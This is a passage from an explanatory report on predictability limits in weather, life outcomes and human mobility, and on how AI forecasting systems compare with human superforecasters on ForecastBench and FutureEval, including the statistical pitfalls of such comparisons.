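Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, using GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model. They ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere on a past date and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting conditions had contributed to the error, adjusted all of them slightly, and repeated the process many times. At first they compared only two days of weather, then gradually extended this to 14 days, or 32 for some dates.

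They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error after ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For the 61 dates with the longer comparison, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, by the usual standard of a 0.6 correlation with the actual weather pattern, and showed some detectable skill up to day 33. The adjustments were no larger than the typical errors in such estimates of the atmosphere.

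These predictions used information about the weather they were supposed to predict, so they were not ordinary forecasts. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that some starting conditions let a model follow the real weather for a month, but say nobody knows how to find such conditions in time for a forecast. They think the most natural explanation is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns really are that predictable.

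But a chaotic model may also be easy to steer. Tiny changes to its starting conditions lead to very different weather three weeks later, so someone who already knows the outcome can search for a change that leads to it. Similarly, someone who simulates ten million sequences of 20 coin tosses will almost certainly find one that matches a real coin's last 20 tosses, but this doesn't make the coin predictable. The fit to the weather was much more constrained, since the starting conditions contained only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to reproduce. However, successive weather maps resemble each other, so the constraint is weaker than this figure suggests.

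Vonich and Hakim also tried the adjustments in a second machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather. After four days the error was 21% lower, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Part of the difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted numbers. But if the adjustments had mainly corrected real errors in the estimate of the atmosphere, they should have helped both models almost equally. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments corrected a mixture of measurement errors and GraphCast's own faults. Adding the average of all 732 adjustments to every starting condition reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the gain came from changes specific to each date.

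Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They found that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's limit depends, and they attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has four networks, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, and the researchers ran each one separately. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but with one-hour steps, the errors grew fast and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

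A model that lacks the mechanism behind the limit cannot show that the atmosphere lacks that mechanism too. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, which does contain small motions, and that errors in these motions may have little effect on large patterns. This is possible, so it is less certain that two weeks is the final limit for predicting large-scale weather, though the test has not extended the range of any real forecast.

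### Hurricane forecasts

The evidence of room for improvement is clearer at short range. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's AI model predicts the path, strength and wind extent of tropical cyclones three days ahead as accurately, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. The test used storms from 2023 and 2024, and the company equates the gain to about a decade of earlier progress. TechSpot reported preliminary figures for the 2025 Atlantic season in which the model also beat the official human forecasts.

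These results don't conflict with the two-week limit, since they concern forecasts up to five days ahead. They show that the best earlier forecasts fell well short of what the available measurements allowed. The model works with data on a 28 km grid, 100 times coarser than traditional models use, even though forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail. Google DeepMind says it does not fully understand why this works. Nobody has established how much further such forecasts can improve. As of 2021, there was still no conclusive confirmation of a limit for storm strength (Kieu, *Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity*).

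### 160 teams and one task

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams submitted valid entries for the same prediction task. The data came from a long-running survey of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

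The organizers scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (mean squared error of always stating the average).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it.

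Like the Brier score, R² does not measure how close a prediction is to the ceiling. In the first section's example, judges who use the original information perfectly get an R² of 1 − 0.17/0.21, or 0.19, and judges who also use the new source perfectly get 0.40. The winning score for grades was also 0.19, and we can't tell from that score alone whether it was the best possible or less than half of the best possible.

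The argument for a limit depends on the teams having failed in similar ways. The teams used many different methods, but even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Combining the entries improved the predictions only slightly. All the teams did well on most of the children and badly on the same few. Matthew Salganik, the lead organizer, speculated in an interview with Maffeo and Rudin that no approach would do substantially better "with these data and this task".

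That restriction is essential because the teams all had the same variables and learned from the same 2,121 families. If a pattern is too complicated to learn from 2,121 examples, every team will miss it and their predictions will still agree. Sara McLanahan, a co-organizer who had long led the survey, suggested in an article by Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. Having too few families to learn from is another possible explanation.

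### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to look for the causes (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. To avoid leading the conversation, the main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

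Some errors came from events after age nine. One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, began to struggle at school after her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy they call Charles briefly attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. Other errors came from things the survey could have recorded but did not, such as the elderly neighbor who got a girl called Lola ready for school every morning. The survey also measured some things too crudely. A girl called Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest option, for her relationship with her mother, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

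All three causes raise the lowest possible error for the Challenge's information set, but they don't all limit prediction in general. Another question in the survey at age nine could have captured Lola's neighbor, and a survey at age 14 could have recorded the death of Bella's father. The interviews can't show how much of the total error each cause explains, or how much the missing facts would have improved predictions. Many children lose a parent and keep their grades up, and a bad result is easy to explain once it is known.

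Lundberg and colleagues also describe the error that comes from learning from too few cases. If an expert reduced the variables to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, a model would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 families. More families would reduce this error. More variables could reduce the lowest possible error but would make it harder to reach.

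Later work with the same survey supports a narrow interpretation of the Challenge. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01. On outcomes from the Challenge, the results were similar to the winners'. But R² reached 0.53 for household income and 0.62 for the child's height, so some outcomes can be predicted fairly well from the same survey. For height, a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did as well as the best of the thousands of complex models.

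Cantrell and colleagues used established methods like those in the Challenge, and they say that newer ones have not been tested on these data. They also cite a study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a large government registry, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. Researchers with only the registry might all have predicted poorly and concluded that births are hard to predict.

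### Human movement

In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues calculated a limit on predicting people's movements without comparing any forecasters. Using three months of records from about 50,000 mobile phone users, they found that the best possible method could name a person's next location from the earlier ones 93% of the time.

The calculation begins by turning each person's record into a sequence of places, one for each time step. A compression algorithm then estimates the sequence's entropy rate H, which is the average uncertainty about the next place, measured in bits, given all the earlier ones. (A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.) The more regular a person's habits, the better the sequence compresses and the lower H is. Finally, if the person visits N places, the highest possible accuracy Π is the solution of

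H = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right, and the last measures the uncertainty about which other place is correct if the guess is wrong. For someone who visits 50 places and has an entropy rate of 0.8 bits, the formula gives a limit of 93%.

This figure depends heavily on the time step. Suppose a person changes location four times a day. Someone who always predicts "the same place as before" is right in at least 20 of 24 hourly predictions, or 83%, and in 99.7% of predictions made every minute. Using larger areas also makes this guess more accurate, because people leave them less often. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) argues that the high published limits mostly reflect people staying where they are. Counting only actual moves lowered the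 limit to about 71%.

Other estimates differ too. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites work that put the limit at 81–85% after accounting for which places a person could reach in time. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) lists later estimates of 88% and 65%. It also describes researchers whose predictions were more accurate than the limit they had calculated. They attributed this to changes in people's habits, which the calculation assumes are stable.

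Errors in estimating H can have the same result. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) explains that compression usually overestimates the entropy of short records, because the algorithm has not yet processed enough repetition. If the estimate for the person above were 1.2 bits instead of 0.8, the formula would give a limit of 88%, and a method that was right 90% of the time would seem to exceed it. A method may also legitimately exceed the limit by using more information, such as the locations of a person's friends, because the limit is calculated only from the person's own past movements.

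### Which arguments have proved sturdy?

The two-week estimate for weather has lasted longest. It goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Later simulations have changed it, but not by much. Vonich and Hakim cite experiments in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. The physical mechanism behind the estimate implies that each improvement in measurement should extend forecasts by less than the one before, which researchers can check.

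Limits based on the weakness of one method have held up much less well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data. The estimate was based on the nearest-neighbor method, which does badly in high dimensions. Neural networks trained on about 40 years of data now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures.

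The formula behind the mobility limit is still correct, but the number it gives has changed with almost every new choice of data and time step. The Challenge's result has held so far, but it has only been tested with similar methods on the same survey. If AI systems and human experts level off at the same score on some task, that similarly suggests a limit for the information they share, and one new measurement could be enough to change that limit.

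## How do AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters?

On questions about politics, economics and other current events, the best AI systems now score about as well as the best human forecasters. The evidence comes mainly from two ongoing tests, ForecastBench and FutureEval. Both ask about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the AI systems cannot have learned the answers in training, as the research group Epoch AI says of ForecastBench. The tests differ in who the human forecasters are, when they made their forecasts, and how forecasts are scored.

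The human standard comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s he began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts, and in 2005 he reported that the experts had done barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later described a small group who did much better and called them *superforecasters*. The word now means people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

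An AI forecaster is usually a program built around one or more language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes two designs from early 2026. The AI company xAI let its Grok model search the web and run calculations, then averaged eight forecasts. A program built by the company Cassi breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

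### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, describes two kinds of yes-or-no question, each worth half of the overall score. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices, economic indicators and counts of armed conflicts. The market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or publish forecasts. One was whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

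Since March 2026 the institute has reported scores on a scale called the Brier Index. Always saying 50% earns 50 points, and perfect foresight earns 100. The published figures fit the formula

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

In autumn 2026, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 points, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special preparation a little over 61. The first two figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097 that differ by less than 0.001. Harford points out that 68.9 is far from perfect foresight, since someone who gave a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would get the same score.

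The superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in mid-2024, and the benchmark uses the median of their answers to each question. The AI systems have answered new questions since then, and Bastani and colleagues state that the latest systems had no questions in common with the superforecasters. The institute therefore adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions.

A simple version of such an adjustment uses an older AI model that answered both sets of questions. Suppose that on the 2024 questions the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.10 and the older model 0.14. On the 2026 questions, the older model scores 0.11 and a new system 0.07. The superforecasters and the new system each beat the older model by 0.04, so they get the same adjusted score. But this assumes that the superforecasters would also have beaten the older model by 0.04 on the 2026 questions. If they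 would have beaten it by 0.06, they would be 0.02 ahead of the new system. ForecastBench's statistical model is more elaborate, but it also has to estimate how people would have done on questions they never saw.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

Superforecasters were still ahead of AI in October 2025. The best model tested in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101. In early 2026 the superforecasters' lead over the best systems was 0.017, which Bastani and colleagues equated to about a year of AI progress. They extrapolated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

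It happened a little sooner. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July the institute announced that several were "statistically indistinguishable" from them overall. The superforecasters still ranked first, so the institute calculated how likely a lead at least as large as theirs would be by chance. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would still lead by at least this much about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

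A high p-value means only that the data are compatible with the systems being equal to the superforecasters. The data may also be compatible with a modest lead for either side, so none of these figures shows equality. The figures for xAI and Google DeepMind somewhat favor the humans. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. The institute considers this significant because these questions often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data. But Cassi's system also looks at the market price and may revise its forecast if the two differ, so part of its score may come from the people who set that price.

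The institute attached several caveats:

- It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time."
- The rankings may shift as more events are decided.
- The confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.
- The superforecasters' median is a point of reference and not a maximum, so AI systems may go on to exceed it.

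Early rankings have already proved unstable once. The institute also keeps a preliminary table that covers only dataset questions, where a system can appear about ten days after submitting its forecasts. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in this table. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that three of them had dropped below by mid-April. The lead looked more solid in July, when 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

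### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

The main critic of these claims is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. It would lose sales if customers decided a cheap AI system was just as good. Its arguments still deserve attention because the institute accepts some of them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from July 2026, objects that the human score comes from one round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. It also argues that the round did not show superforecasters at their best. They worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams of forecasters beat individuals. The company says about eight people answered each question, under severe time pressure. It typically uses at least 16 for its own clients, and they discuss the question and revise their forecasts as news comes in.

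If the objection about teamwork is right, ForecastBench underrates superforecasters. The age of the baseline could bias the comparison either way, because nobody knows whether the adjustment makes the 2024 forecasts look better or worse than they were. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update complained that the test is unfair to the AI, because it compares one system with the median forecast of a group of people, which usually beats most members of the group. The complaint is fair for a single model, but less so for Cassi's and xAI's entries, which also combine several forecasts.

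Good Judgment's other main objection is to the questions. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data. Even some of ForecastBench's market questions are very different. The institute's own examples included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports or climate records help a lot in forecasting both. AI developers also now know what kinds of dataset question to expect and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024.

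The company has less evidence that superforecasters would win on harder questions. It says AI models have not equaled them in its client work, but admits the sample is small. It also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the financial markets. Superforecasters, it says, have consistently beaten those markets. The Federal Reserve normally makes only eight interest-rate decisions a year, so a few decisions could account for the difference.

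The institute had acknowledged part of this before the dispute. Its report on a February 2026 survey, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, says some participants warned that the frozen baseline, the many data-heavy questions and the repeated attempts by AI systems could exaggerate AI's skill. One superforecaster said that with enough attempts, some system would eventually pass the human baseline by luck.

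In July the institute promised a new superforecaster round and updated dataset questions for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in mid-October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and it does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment expects that another round like the last would also go out of date. It would prefer an ongoing public contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions from decision-makers.

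The organizers of a new round will also have to decide whether forecasters may use AI, a question that hardly mattered in 2024. Top forecasters now use it for research, as de Neufville (2026) observes in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. If the organizers allow this, the new baseline will measure people using AI, and if they forbid it, they will again be testing superforecasters under conditions in which they don't normally work.

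### Ten professionals against ten bots

FutureEval avoids the frozen baseline by recruiting human forecasters for each season in which it compares people with AI. Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and build a track record, organizes it. Each season, experienced forecasters whom Metaculus calls Pros answer some of the same questions as AI programs, or bots.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for spring 2026, when 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, which were chosen at random apart from some scheduling constraints. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Metaculus gave the Pros three days for each question and let them see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had to answer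 in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts. These conditions meet two of Good Judgment's objections, because the humans are current and can work together, but the company notes that the questions are all short-term.

Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones cannot influence the choice. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the bot team gave probability b to what actually happened and the Pro team gave it probability c, the bots' score is

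100 × ln(b/c).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 50% and the bots gave it 41%, the bots' score is about −20.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
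| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The two 2024 seasons are only of historical interest, because the bots used models that are now long out of date. The clear change came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, since the confidence intervals for those two seasons do not overlap. When Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin", Metaculus had not yet published the spring result.

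The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. The Pros' lead of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that they were better. Assuming the same kind of test as in spring, this p-value implies the wide interval in the table, and the true difference could be several points either way. The improvement since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784), and the two 2026 seasons don't show whether the bots are still gaining on the Pros.

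In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, yet the average score was close to zero because many of the bots' wins were larger. As in the earlier die example, the side that wins more often can still have the worse average, so counting wins would overstate the Pros' advantage. In the Metaculus report's breakdown of the spring scores by question type, the bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on questions that asked for a number, but the samples were small.

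### How individual forecasters ranked

The Pros did better individually than as a team. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together for spring 2026, Pros took nine of the top ten places. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth, and a bot from the company Preseen came eleventh, just ahead of the last Pro. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. The best bot beat six of the ten Pros, up from one in spring.

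These rankings depend partly on luck and on how many questions each bot answered, because Metaculus ranks by total score. Another Preseen bot answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions and came 15th, but it had the fifth-highest average score per question.

A team of bots can match a team of Pros even if the Pros are better individually, because averaging removes more error when the members make different mistakes. In the spring season, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while a team of ten bots scored −1.25. The Pros may gain less from averaging because they see each other's forecasts, though Metaculus has not tested this. Adding weak bots makes a team worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.1.

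Most AI models on their own are also weaker than the specialized bots. In spring Metaculus entered 65 simple bots that searched for news and answered a standard prompt, and the best one, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that building a good forecasting program around a model improves its forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models trail specialized bots by about six months and expects the general models to match top humans by the end of 2026.

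### The Metaculus Cups

People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, which has about 50 questions per season. Humans came first and second in the spring 2026 cup, and Preseen's AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On August 20, with the summer cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places, de Neufville reports.

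With so few questions, luck strongly affects the rankings. Astral Codex Ten compared the spring top ten with the interim summer standings in July and found only two of the humans and two of the bots in the top ten again. One of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. Even de Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has a reason to promote such results, calls them "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions."

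Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. It is defensible to say that they equal top humans, but there is little evidence that they beat them. Superforecasters were still slightly ahead overall on ForecastBench in the autumn, and Pro forecasters narrowly won both FutureEval seasons in 2026.

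### Which of the four claims do the results support?

The first claim, that AI is better than a typical person, is well supported for the best specialized systems. They lead ordinary people by six points on ForecastBench, about as much as superforecasters do. Language models without special preparation were still slightly behind ordinary people on that benchmark in the autumn.

The results do not support the second claim, that AI is better than the best individual forecasters. The best bot beat most of the Pros in summer 2026, but four Pros finished ahead of every bot. A temporary lead in a 50-question cup is not enough evidence to outweigh that result.

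They also don't support the third claim, that AI is better than the best human aggregate forecast. The best systems have roughly matched the median of a group of superforecasters and the combined forecast of ten Pros. FutureEval is the stronger test of this claim, because both sides answered the same questions at about the same time and could search the same public sources. A large team of superforecasters working as Good Judgment recommends might do better than either group, but the company's only comparisons with AI cover a small sample of its client work and the interest-rate decisions.

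Neither test can settle the fourth claim, that AI is near the ceiling. FutureEval gives only the difference between two teams, and ForecastBench's Brier score of about 0.097 doesn't show how much of the error is avoidable. De Neufville mentions that forecasting bots still cannot open some web pages that people read without difficulty, which is a small sign that some of the AI error is avoidable.

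## When does a forecasting score show skill?

A forecaster can get a good score without much judgment. The forecaster may have had access to someone else's forecast, been given easy questions, or been lucky. In tests on past events, an AI system may have had access to the outcome. All of these things have happened in comparisons of AI and human forecasters, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them.

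### Questions that come with a price

ForecastBench's organizers show forecasters the prediction platform's own probability, or price, for each market question. This price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting it unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index as of August 2026. On the same questions, the superforecasters' median scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Copying the price therefore achieves about four fifths of the superforecasters' lead over someone who always says 50%.

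Most entries scored no higher than the copier. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is the price ForecastBench uses for scoring. It found that 442 did significantly worse than this price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This price is more accurate than the older one that forecasters saw (a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084), so some of the 442 may have lost only to the newer price. A simpler count from the published leaderboard avoids this problem, with 204 of the 273 entries (75%) scoring no higher than the copier.

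Language models score much higher when they can see the market price. The organizers run their own simple models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. The models' median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than if they had copied the price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in ForecastBench's original results. The best overall AI system had a Brier score of 0.109 on market questions, worse than the 0.096 for the prices in its prompt.

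Good Judgment suspected that the leading systems copy the market price, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from one anonymous entry near the top were within half a percentage point of the market price, but warns that such a resemblance doesn't show how a system arrived at its forecast. The system may have used the price in the prompt, looked up a newer one, or reached the same number independently, and outside teams don't publish their prompts. On half of the market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so any competent forecaster will be close to it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of them wrote that they had taken them into account.

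Hiding the market price may not be enough, because AI systems can find human forecasts elsewhere. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning online since May 2023. An AI system that has read those pages can match the crowd's score by repeating the crowd's forecast.

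A more informative test is whether combining the AI's forecasts with the market price improves on the price alone. Alur and colleagues tried this on 1,610 questions from actively traded markets. Their system was less accurate than the price, scoring 0.126 against 0.111, but the combination did better than the price alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect. On 76 of ForecastBench's market questions, the same system beat the price, scoring 0.075 against 0.097, so market prices are much harder to beat in some tests than in others.

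### Easy questions and hard ones

Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, as the earlier example of a dry climate showed. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the extreme case of a prediction site with markets on coin flips and on rolls of a 20-sided die. The correct forecast has an expected score of 0.25 for the coin and 0.0475 for any one face of the die, but neither requires insight.

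Scores also differ a lot between real topics. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models 3,000 questions from the platform Polymarket, with no other information. On recent events, the four Claude models had overall scores between 0.183 and 0.192, but one of them, Opus 4.1, scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. The topic therefore mattered much more than which of these four models made the forecast. To allow for this, Li and colleagues compared each pair of models only on questions both had answered. They also reported that always forecasting the overall frequency would score 0.216.

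Even inaccurate forecasters can score well on questions whose answers are nearly certain. If an event has a 3% chance, a forecaster who says 3% has an expected score of 0.029. One who says 8% gives more than twice the true probability but has an expected score of 0.032. Both scores look excellent, and they barely differ. A test with many such questions will produce low scores and small gaps between forecasters.

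For market questions, ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment subtracts the squared error of the due-date price from the forecaster's squared error. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions from their 2024 round that have been decided, and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. To convert this to the Brier Index, the organizers add the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026:

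100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) ≈ 75.6.

The average difficulty of the questions changes as more of them are decided. It rose by 37% between April and August, and the superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 although their forecasts had not changed. Comparing Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score would put the humans 3.7 points ahead, but Cassi led by one point in the August table. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score, which does not drift in this way.

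The adjusted score assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. But Dominus found that forecasters did best, relative to the market, when the price was close to 50%, so a forecaster who happens to get many such questions will look too good. Correcting for this would improve the superforecasters' score by 0.0006, a negligible amount.

The choice of scale can affect conclusions about progress, because a trend that is straight when plotted in Brier scores is curved on the Brier Index. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, switching to the Brier Index moved one extrapolated date for AI parity from March to May 2027.

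### How many questions are enough?

Suppose every event in a tournament has a 50% chance. One forecaster always says 50%, and a rival always says 60%. The first forecaster's penalty is 0.25 on every question. The rival's penalty is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so the rival does either 0.09 better or 0.11 worse than the first forecaster. On average the rival does 0.01 worse, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.1 per question, ten times as large.

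Luck averages out slowly. Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the average difference is 0.1/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tournament needs

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 780 questions.

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 sets the chance of passing it at 80%. The rival would finish ahead 24% of the time with 50 questions, as in a season of the Metaculus Cup, and about 16% of the time with 99, as in FutureEval's spring season.

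In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) give a general formula for the variance of the difference between two forecasters' penalties. If the forecasters state probabilities b and p and the true probability is q, the variance is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². For 50/50 events and forecasts that typically differ by 15 percentage points, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a gap of 0.02 in average penalty takes about 350 questions, and detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 1,400. Both figures assume a one-sided test, which needs somewhat fewer questions than a two-sided one.

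Small tests therefore tend to find "no significant difference", which does not prove equal skill. In the example, a 50-question test would miss the gap about nine times out of ten.

Researchers who want to show that two forecasters are equally good need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest gap in average score they consider unimportant, say 0.01, and then conclude that the forecasters are equally good only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If the per-question difference in scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval with 99 questions extends 0.017 on either side of the estimate, so no result could pass. Two equally skilled forecasters would need about 860 questions for an 80% chance of passing.

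The wider the margin in an equivalence test, the easier the test is to pass. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticizes a 2024 paper by Schoenegger and colleagues, who compared a group of language models with a human crowd on 31 questions and reported that the two were equivalent, using a margin of 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19. A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, only 0.06 worse, and so would also have counted as equivalent to the crowd. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and declares a conflict of interest, but anyone can check this arithmetic.

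### Linked questions and long leaderboards

These sample sizes are right only if the questions are independent, and often they are not. The 1,610 questions in Alur and colleagues' harder test come from only 322 markets, because the researchers asked about each market at five different dates. All five questions have the same answer, so one surprise counts five times. If ρ is the correlation between the score differences on questions from the same market, the test gives about as much information as 1,610/(1 + 4ρ) independent questions. That is about 540 if ρ is 0.5, and 322 if ρ is 1. The same news can also affect different markets, which reduces the number further.

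Scores can also reward gambling when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025. This person could guess who will win the presidential election and base every other forecast on that guess. Suppose 20 questions depend entirely on the winner and the race is even. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who picks a winner and answers 90% or 10% accordingly scores 0.01 if the guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out that ranking forecasters by their number of top-ten finishes also rewards gambling.

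In its contests between people and bots, Metaculus gives linked questions less weight. It has also published its method of analysis before the outcomes were known, so nobody could choose a method afterward that favored one side.

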